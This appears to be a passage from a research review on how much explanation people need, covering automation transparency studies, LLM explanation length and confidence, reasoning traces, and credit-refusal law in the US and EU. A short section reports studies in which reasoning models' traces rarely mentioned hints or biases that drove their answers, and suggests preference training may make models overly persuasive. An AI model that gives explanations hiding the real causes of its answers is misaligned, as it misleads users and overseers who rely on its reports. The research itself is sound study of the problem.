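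Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans. Another added the program's reasons, using text and a wheel-shaped chart of factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed what the program was uncertain about. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the figures for the second and third displays. Approximate figures for the first can be calculated from the gains given in the same paper.

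| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Someone who always accepted Plan A would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5 percent. With the plans alone, people did only slightly better than that:

(5 × 76% + 3 × 55%) / 8 ≈ 68%

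The same calculation gives about 80 percent when people were given reasons and 86 percent when they were also given information about uncertainty. The reasons improved both kinds of decision, while the information about uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad plans.

These gains came without a measurable change in response time or workload. People trusted the program's choice of plan more with the fullest display than with the plans alone, but their trust in its analysis of information stayed about the same. They rated the display easier to use when it included reasons, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise this rating further. A designer who relied on usability ratings would have missed the 14-point improvement in rejecting bad plans.

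In the apartment experiments, by contrast, seeing how a model worked made people worse at catching its errors. The results may differ because Mercado's participants could compare the program's reasons with messages they had received and see what the plan had failed to account for. The note on uncertainty also pointed to something specific to check, much like the warning about unusual apartments.

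### When one more detail undoes the benefit

Bhaskara also describes a 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy of vehicles. They had to answer messages from command and look out for threats while a program recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and how long ago it had been reported.

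People who saw the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. This benefit disappeared when the age of the report was added. Bhaskara takes the result as a sign that too much information can make operators complacent. The ambiguity of the added information seems a better explanation than its length, because it was only a few words long and an hour-old report of fog might or might not still be accurate.

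The second group accepted the fewest bad recommendations but rated the system less usable than the other two groups did. It also gave the lowest trust ratings, though these were not reliably lower than those of the group that saw only the recommendation. As in the braking experiment, the best performance came with a version people liked less. But when Wright and colleagues counted correct acceptances and correct rejections together, the second group did only marginally better than the first.

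Information about uncertainty doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues report an experiment with a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted its actions better when the display showed the robot's own predictions, but adding how uncertain these were brought no further improvement. These participants kept track of the robot while watching for threats, but they never had to correct it. Mercado's participants had to decide whether to overrule a program, so they had more use for knowing where it might be wrong.

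### How often more information helps

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021. The benefits depended on what people had to do.

| Task | Studies | Effect of more information |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Usually more accurate decisions, with no added workload |
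| Supervise a system and step in when needed | 5 | Usually better performance, with some exceptions |
| Only watch a system | 6 | Unclear, since only one study measured performance |

Three of four studies found that people were better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones when they had more information, and the fourth found no difference. The effect on speed was less consistent. People responded more slowly in one study, faster in two, and at about the same speed in another.

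Across all types of task, nine studies measured situation awareness. More information sometimes improved it and sometimes made no difference, but never reduced it. Only two studies found an increase in workload. In one, people supervised a robot that explained its movements, for instance that it had detected an obstacle on the left and would turn right. The fuller explanation added that the robot was turning "in order to avoid a collision", which most people would have guessed. This gave people more to read without improving their situation awareness or performance.

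Van de Merwe and colleagues did not combine the results into an average effect, because many of the studies reported too few statistics. The studies also differed widely in the kinds of information they gave people. The review therefore shows that more information often helps, but not how much it helps.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually makes people's use of advice more accurate, but in some studies it has made them less accurate by making them more inclined to agree with the system.

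Newer experiments have tried to separate the kinds of information that earlier studies combined. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) varied whether people managing unmanned vehicles got a recommendation and how much other information they saw. The other information improved decision accuracy only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. People given more information also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the system more than people given a medium amount.

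*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested a simpler way to express uncertainty, showing some participants whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. This had no overall effect on accuracy. When confidence was lower, people rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. In Mercado's experiment, people given information about uncertainty got better at rejecting bad plans without getting worse at accepting good ones. Knowing that fog could slow a vehicle may help more than knowing that the program is only somewhat confident, because people can check whether the fog matters. No experiment described here compared the two directly.

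### Time pressure, training and display design

These experiments provide little evidence about whether people need shorter explanations when they have less time. In 2017, Bhaskara wrote that researchers still needed to find out whether time pressure or extra work would reduce the benefits of transparency. Nobody had tested the suggestion about leaving out the reasons either. Koo's drivers had only about a second between the message and the braking, while Mercado's operators chose between written plans. The two experiments differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show what effect the extra time had.

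Information can also be useful even when it takes people more time and effort. Chen and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Tove Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets with the help of a program. People were more accurate when they knew how accurate and uncertain the sensors were, but they took longer and reported more workload. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long a decision can wait.

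Training might let people manage with shorter messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that drivers could learn in advance that "Obstacle ahead" also means the car is about to brake. The students in their experiment practiced for only five minutes, and the researchers did not test whether more practice would have changed how the students drove.

Twelve of the 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues tested people who were not experts in the task, typically students or members of the public, so most of the research also provides little evidence about trained professionals. In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 nautical navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance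 in Supervisory Control*, reports that greater transparency did not affect mental workload in this setting.

Three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators suggest that the effect of information about automation depends on how it is displayed. In the first two, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson added information about automatic actions to the displays, partly by putting it next to the equipment concerned. Operators responded faster to problems, noticed more of them and reported less workload. In the third, separate screens showed what a program running the whole plant was doing. Operators noticed fewer problems and checked information less often than they did without those screens.

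The separate screens may have drawn attention away from the plant. However, the third experiment also used a more powerful program that controlled the whole plant, so the position of the information may not be the only reason for the difference. Professional training did not prevent the harm.

### More causes or other kinds of information

In most of these studies, greater transparency included information other than additional causes. Koo's combined message gave the same single cause as "Obstacle ahead" and added only a description of what the car was doing. In the convoy experiment, the second group got a reason for the recommendation, and the third was told how old that reason was. Mercado's third display showed what information the program lacked, which improved people's rejection of bad plans slightly more than the reasons had.

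Only the step from a bare plan to a plan with reasons clearly added causal factors, and it compared giving no factors with giving some. Mercado's second display showed several factors, so we can't tell whether people would have done as well with only the two most important. The results support giving operators reasons when they have to accept or reject a recommendation, but they don't show whether explaining only the key factors works better than explaining all of them.

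Dana can read her letter as slowly as she likes, so the evidence on workload has little bearing on how long the letter should be. That evidence is more relevant to a bank employee who has to approve or overturn the program's decisions all day. A note that the bank couldn't confirm one of Dana's missed payments might be more useful to that employee than the ten smaller deductions, because it would show which part of the decision to check.

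## Language models: long explanations and confidence

People who ask a chatbot about physics or history often can't check the answer, so they have to judge it from the text alone, unlike an operator who reads that fog may slow a vehicle and can check the weather. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write that text at almost any length. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, it usually gives reasons to believe the answer instead of a record of what produced it.

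In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of language models' explanations affects people's confidence. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 but used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now old models.

### Nine ways to explain one answer

Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants got multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and others got trivia. The models answered only 50 to 63 percent of the questions correctly.

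In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had varied in two ways:

- The explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".
- It was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or gave no reasons at all (9 words).

This made nine versions for each question, and each person saw only one of them.

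### More confidence without better judgment

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. The data were 25 times as probable if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they did not (a Bayes factor of 25). The wording about certainty also strongly affected people's confidence.

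Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data were about four times as probable if there was no real difference as if there was one.

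These scores may be low partly because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence. An explanation could begin with "I am sure" when the model's answer was close to a guess, which would have misled people whatever the explanation's length. But people did only slightly better with the default explanations, scoring about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

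Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed the second experiment, keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not get better at answering the multiple-choice questions, presumably because they could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing the right one.

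### Why this matters for preference tests

Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. With short explanations, users accept 30 of each. With long explanations, they accept 40 of each. The 10 extra right answers they accept are offset by the 10 extra wrong ones, so they judge 50 of the 100 answers correctly either way. If a researcher asks users only which explanations they find more convincing, they will probably choose the long ones.

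Testing explanations only on right answers would make this worse, because any increase in confidence would then look like an improvement.

Preference tests can also change the explanations people get, because developers train language models partly on people's choices between answers. Steyvers and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and they suspect that this training teaches models to write overly convincing ones. They did not test this. They also suggest that models may write such explanations because they tend to follow an answer with text that supports it.

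*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues that found a similar effect on trust. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies within the explanations.

These results don't show that people want more causes, because a model with no length limit may repeat itself or define terms instead of adding another argument.

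### Reasoning that helps a model but not a reader

Many newer models write a long passage of reasoning, which researchers call a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace looks like an exhaustive explanation because it seems to contain every step. But developers train models to write it because it improves their answers, not because people find it clear.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared these two uses. They trained four small models on questions about events that happened at the same time. Each question came with the right answer and one of four kinds of text:

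- the full trace from a model called DeepSeek R1
- a summary of that trace in under 100 words
- an explanation that another model wrote afterwards
- a short, correct derivation that a conventional program produced from the relevant facts.

Training on the full traces gave the most accurate answers in three of the four models. The correct derivations were among the least useful for training.

People, by contrast, rated the full traces below the summaries and the correct derivations. Bhambri and colleagues showed each kind of text to 25 people, who read five examples and rated them on five-point scales. On measures such as whether people could follow each step, the full traces scored about 3.3 to 3.5, the summaries 4.2 to 4.6, and the correct derivations 4.6 to 4.9. People also found the full traces the most demanding and frustrating to read.

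The full traces even got the lowest rating for having no major gaps (3.33, against 4.54 for the summaries), although the summaries left out most of the text. Readers may lose track of the connections in a long, rambling passage and conclude that some are missing.

The study measured how well people felt they understood, but didn't test whether they did. Bhambri and colleagues report significance tests only for the comparison between the full traces and the correct derivations, so the evidence for the summaries is weaker. They also call the ratings medians, though the figures look like means. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a trace as a finished explanation just because it helps a model get the right answer.

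### Full reasoning, summaries and arguments

Palod and colleagues tested whether people could use such texts to judge answers. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. A fifth of the participants saw each version in the table.

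| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | Not asked |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

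Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures don't support this well. Full reasoning traces led people to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, and produced as many correct judgments as arguments for and against did. Palod and colleagues also state that only the arguments for and against helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary did both too, by smaller margins.

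All these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The gap between seeing nothing and seeing both sides is about seven judgments, which could easily be due to chance. The results still give some reason to try showing people the case against an answer. Mercado's operators similarly rejected more bad plans when they saw what the program was uncertain about.

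Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People rated the argument for the answer highest and the full reasoning lowest. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it could not be a record of how the AI reached its answer. This argument also led people to accept the most wrong answers.

People who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87 percent of the answers, compared with 36 percent among those who did not. Reasoning that seemed helpful may have persuaded people to accept the answers, but people who had already decided that an answer was wrong might also have called its reasoning unhelpful.

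No version in this experiment showed only the decisive reasons. The summaries came closest, but they shortened the whole trace instead of picking out the steps that mattered most.

### Finding the faulty step

The format of the reasoning may matter as much as the amount people see. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. They planted one error in some of the reasoning traces and asked participants to find the faulty step. Afterward, participants chose the format they preferred overall.

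| Format | Preferred it | Found the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then its use | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by steps, was much worse than plain steps for finding errors. But it won the preference vote by only two people, which is weak evidence that people wanted the wrong format. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, plain steps got the most votes (16 of 50).

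The figures for correct reasoning are less reliable. There appear to have been about 2 false alarms in 26 trials for plain steps and 5 in 26 for the plan, a difference that chance could explain. The prompts also differed between formats, so wording and detail varied along with layout.

*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reports even less difference between formats. Eighteen graduate students saw the reasoning behind 12 attempts at a question, presented as separate texts with vote counts, as a debate, or as a diagram that merged shared steps. Their accuracy on questions about the reasoning was between 79 and 82 percent in every format. With so few people, the study could have missed a real difference.

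Missing steps may be harder to notice than false ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judged reasoning with deliberate flaws. They missed the flaw and still reported high reliance in 27.5 percent of trials where a step was missing and 14.5 percent of trials where the reasoning contradicted itself. This is a particular risk for key-factor explanations because they always leave something out.

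### Ranking coverage and redundancy separately

A single rating can't show whether people like an explanation because it includes the important information or because it omits unimportant details. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Sun, Warren and colleagues asked 12 people to rank explanations on these two qualities separately. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the experiment.

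Each participant saw ten claims, each with two pieces of evidence, a model's verdict and how certain the model was. Participants ranked three explanations of the model's certainty or uncertainty on coverage (including all the important information), non-redundancy (avoiding repetition and irrelevant material), helpfulness, consistency and overall quality.

The model wrote three versions of the explanations. For the ordinary version, the researchers prompted it to find the three agreements or conflicts in the evidence that most affected its certainty. For the guided version, they supplied three that they had extracted from the model's internal activity. For the steered version, they also directed the model's attention to the passages involved as it wrote.

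| Criterion | Average rank, ordinary | Average rank, guided | Average rank, steered | A new version came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 72% |
| Non-redundancy | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 | 76% |
| Overall quality | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 68% |

Lower ranks are better. The steered version ranked best on both coverage and non-redundancy, so participants did not have to trade one for the other. On overall quality, it ranked very slightly behind the guided version.

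These percentages are close to chance. Two of the three explanations were new versions, so people choosing at random would have put one of them first about 67 percent of the time. The result for overall quality is almost exactly 67 percent, and the other two results are only a little higher.

Twelve people each ranked ten claims, giving only 120 rankings per criterion, and they rarely agreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement on non-redundancy was below 0.1 for all four sets of claims. Agreement on coverage was 0.49 for one set but below 0.03 for two others. Sun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task and to differences between individuals.

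The experiment also can't show how many reasons people want, because all three prompts asked the model to discuss three reasons. It is mainly useful because it separates the criteria, which could reveal when an explanation covers everything important but buries it in repetition.

### Reasons in the text and causes of the answer

An explanation that people rank highly may still leave out what influenced the model. In automatic tests of the model Sun and colleagues used, the new versions mentioned only 20 to 44 percent of the agreements and conflicts the researchers had supplied. Participants could not see these omissions because they ranked the explanations by comparing them with the claim and the evidence, not with what happened inside the model.

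Reasoning traces have the same weakness. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes the evidence, including a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. When reasoning models in that study relied on hints about the answer, their traces mentioned the hints less than 20 percent of the time. Earlier work by Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models' explanations left out a bias that had influenced their answers. Models trained to reason disclose such influences more often than other models, but still unreliably.

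Picking the most important reasons from a model's trace does not by itself identify the key causes, because the real cause may not appear in it. Summaries have the same problem and may add mistakes.

The scoring program that refused Dana avoids this difficulty because it records the deductions that produced her score. Suppose instead that a language model had refused her and written a fluent list of five reasons, with the missed payments at the top. The bank could cut the list to two, and Dana might find the result clear. But if the name of her employer had caused the refusal and was not on the list, both versions would mislead her. The bank could find this out only by testing the model, for example by changing the employer's name and checking whether the decision changed.

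## Credit refusals: laws that ask for the main reasons

In the United States and the European Union, the law partly determines what lenders tell refused applicants, so lenders can't choose an explanation based only on what customers prefer. Both legal systems favor a short account of what mattered over a full record of the calculation. The main American guidance and the leading European judgment take this position without citing any study of how readers respond to explanations.

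### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that it isn't enough to write that she missed the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, these notices are meant to make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination.

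The official commentary on the regulation, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, says that giving more than four reasons "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant" (*Comment for 1002.9*). This is only advice, as the regulation sets no number. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, so if there were five principal reasons, it would have to give all five.

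The rules are stricter about soundness than about completeness. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she moved in too recently. Readers in the study by Blom and colleagues missed this kind of connection when an explanation left it out.

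The CFPB also issued two circulars on these notices, one about lenders that use complex algorithms and one about the proper use of its sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organization, reports that they were among 67 documents withdrawn that day and argues that lawyers can still use them in court. The bureau wrote in its notice that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" (quoted in Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025).

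Withdrawing the circulars did not change the regulation. In August 2026 the official commentary still contained the advice about four reasons and the requirement that reasons be accurate, with no exception for complex algorithms. A bank that used a language model to refuse applicants could therefore give them the reasons the model wrote only if those were the real reasons for the refusal.

### Key factors behind a credit score

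A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a credit score. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained that Congress had amended the act to require lenders to disclose the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score. Lenders can list a fifth factor if one of the key factors is how often other companies have asked to see the applicant's credit report.

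Key factors explain an applicant's credit score, but a lender may refuse her for a different reason. Dana's score might be low because she missed payments, while a bank might refuse her because her income is too small. The CFPB therefore treats giving the reasons for a refusal and listing the key factors as separate duties, and a lender can't meet the first by doing the second. A notice that followed both rules could give an applicant nine items to read, four reasons and five key factors, even though the official advice is that more than four reasons won't help her.

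### One applicant, different top reasons

A lender has to rank its reasons before it can give the principal ones. Suppose Dana applies to a second bank, whose scorecard awards points for six inputs. The bank approves anyone with at least 170 points, and Dana gets 110.

| Input | Highest possible | Average applicant | Dana | Points below average | Points below highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 80 | 62 | 35 | 27 | 45 |
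| Repayments as a share of income | 60 | 38 | 20 | 18 | 40 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 24 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 70 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| Savings | 50 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 32 |
| Total | 330 | 197 | 110 | 87 | 220 |

Dana lost the most points on her payment history when compared with the average applicant, but on the age of her oldest account when compared with the highest possible score. Few applicants get close to the maximum of 70 points for account age, because they would need an account that has been open for decades. Dana's score for account age is therefore far below the maximum but not far below the average.

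The choice of comparison would also change the rest of the letter. A letter with four reasons would list her payment history, repayments, time in her job and recent applications if it used the average, or her oldest account, payment history, repayments and savings if it used the highest score. Both letters would accurately describe the same program and data.

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The second bank would have trouble defending a comparison with the highest score, because that comparison changes the top reason and two of the four reasons.

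The two approved methods can also produce different top reasons. Suppose applicants who only just passed averaged 48 points for payment history and 40 for repayments, and Dana was within 15 points of them on everything else. She would be 13 points below them on payment history but 20 below on repayments, so her repayments would become the top reason.

The group that the bank compares an applicant with is the foil, and changing the foil changes which causes explain the outcome, as Lipton's famine example showed. Dana's first bank subtracted points from 700, so its list of deductions compares her with an applicant who has none. If the average applicant lost 30 points for repayments and 2 for recent applications, Dana's deductions of 35 and 12 would put her 5 points below average for repayments and 10 below for recent applications. A letter naming her two main reasons would then leave out her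 repayments.

Dana cannot learn from any of these rankings what would have got her the loan. She needed another 60 points at the second bank, and no single input could have added that many. Even a perfect score for her oldest account would have added only 55. Average scores for payment history, repayments and time in her job would together have added 61.

### Why four reasons?

The CFPB's commentary cites no study for its advice about four reasons. The rule on key factors uses the same number, but that doesn't make it independent evidence.

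The experiments described earlier don't supply the missing evidence, because none of them compared a refusal letter that gave four reasons with one that gave five or more. Ahn's participants favored short explanations of a refused loan, and Liedeker and colleagues tested up to three factors.

Any fixed number of reasons will also suit some refusals better than others. At Dana's first bank, even the four largest deductions don't fully account for the refusal, while at the second, three reasons would be enough. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, one reason is enough, and the commentary requires the lender to name it.

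*Regulation B*, by the consultancy Bankers Compliance, says that the firm generally tells clients to disclose all the reasons, rather than stopping at four, so that applicants learn what they would need to fix. Like the official advice, this is an opinion and not a test of what applicants learn.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court documents, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain facts about her equally and gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which did little to explain the refusal.

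In 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged this in another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to tell her. The expert's list came close to an exhaustive explanation:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
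- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether the GDPR required so much. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that a company could not meet its duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither would be "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if its system is complicated.

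The judges gave two main grounds. First, the GDPR requires companies to provide information in a concise and intelligible form. Second, it gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. These arguments from the law's wording and purpose are plausible, but they don't show that CK would have understood a short explanation better than the expert's list. According to Mondaq, the ruling goes further than earlier guidelines, in which regulators had said only that companies did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

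The judges suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough for the firm to tell CK the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. Dana's second bank could do this by writing that average scores for payment history, repayments and time in her job would have got her the loan. The experiments by Celar and Byrne give this suggestion some support, at least for people who have their own decisions to make.

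American lenders may use a bare phrase such as "length of residence", but it would probably not satisfy the European test. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarizes the duty as explaining which data the company used and how it used them.

### The main elements of a decision

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a similar right. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must significantly affect them in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk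 use.

Article 86 does not specify how many elements to give or how to choose them, so European banks will face the same problem of comparison as American ones. It may apply more widely than the right in CK's case, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 covers decisions that an organization takes on the basis of an AI system's output, which could include a loan officer's decision to follow the program's recommendation.

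It is less clear when the right begins. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the act applies from 2 August 2026, but the postponed sections will apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in those sections, and Holistic AI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not list it among the changes, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

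But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the EU market before that date will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. If the same exemption limits Article 86, people refused by an older scoring program might not be able to use the right at all.

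### What regulators and people contesting a decision need

A short list of reasons can leave out a factor that affects many decisions. Suppose Dana's first bank deducted 5 points from everyone living in certain neighborhoods. This deduction would rarely be among an applicant's four largest, so hardly any letters would mention it. Yet the bank would refuse everyone from those neighborhoods who would otherwise have scored between 600 and 604. Even if every letter were accurate, a regulator looking for discrimination would still need the full formula and the results for many applicants.

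Under the European judgment, specialists can examine the whole calculation while the applicant gets a concise account of it. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The judges rejected that general rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

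People who contest a decision may also need more than the main reasons, because the mistake could be in a minor factor. Dana was 20 points short at her first bank. If the bank had wrongly recorded her three recent credit applications and the date she started her job, correcting both errors would add 22 points and get her the loan. The two-factor letter would give her no reason to check either record. A letter with four reasons would mention both but leave out the eight smaller factors, which could also contain mistakes.

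The formula would not help Dana find such errors, just as seeing the model's workings didn't help people in the apartment experiments. She needs the data the bank used about her. European law treats access to this data as a separate right, which CK could use in addition to her right to an explanation.

Even if the data were correct, the firm's account of its method could still be false. CK was refused despite a score that suggested very good credit. The judges held that if the firm's actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain the difference. CK could see the contradiction herself, but someone would have to examine the firm's records to find out which assessment the phone company had relied on.

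## How to build evaluation criteria from this evidence

Lenders know roughly what the law requires in a refusal letter, but they have no standard test of whether a letter works. A bank that wanted such a test would probably start with a questionnaire, because questionnaires are cheap and researchers have already written several.

### What the satisfaction scale rewards

The psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed the explanation satisfaction scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand a system, so the scale is designed to measure preference. Two of the statements people rate, that an explanation has sufficient detail and that it is complete, favor long explanations.

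Suppose a questionnaire has eight statements, each rated from one to five, and two of them concern detail and completeness. If a longer letter scores one point higher on each of those two and the same on the rest, its average rises by a quarter of a point. The bank might conclude that applicants understood more. But text that adds no information can also raise the average this way, since Blom's participants gave a repetitive proof higher marks for detail and completeness but not for satisfaction.

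A statement about padding would instead favor explanations without irrelevant details. In a set of slides, Hoffman (2019) lists "No Irrelevant Details" among the judgments that make up satisfaction. The statement may have little effect, because Bechlivanidis's participants often rated explanations with irrelevant facts as highly as those without.

Questionnaire developers usually check their questionnaires with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. A high value doesn't show that respondents understood anything. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated counterfactuals in 30 scenarios on qualities such as completeness, consistency and trust, and most ratings rose and fell together. Some counterfactuals may have been better in every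 way, but people may also have formed one overall impression and repeated it for each question.

The bank could still use the scale if it reported the answers about detail and completeness separately. It would also need other measures. The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), covers mental models, curiosity, trust and performance as well as satisfaction.

### Testing with and without people

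In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels, according to how closely they resemble real use:

- A functionally grounded test involves no people. The bank could change Dana's payment record and check whether her score moves.
- A human-grounded test gives people a simplified task. Volunteers could read Dana's letter and guess what the program would decide about a similar applicant.
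- An application-grounded test puts the explanation to its real use. Refused applicants could read their own letters and look for mistakes in their records.

Realistic tests take more work, so researchers would like easier ones to predict their results. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined two common shortcuts. One was a proxy task, in which people predict the AI's decision from its explanation, and the other was asking people how much they trusted or preferred a system. Neither predicted how well people did when they made the decisions themselves with the AI's help.

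Later results are mixed. In the apartment experiments, the people who predicted the model best were often worse at correcting its errors. But when Celar and Byrne tested counterfactuals in 2023, the explanations people found more helpful also improved their own decisions. A shortcut can work for one task and fail for another, so the bank would have to run the expensive test at least once to find out whether the shortcut works for its task.

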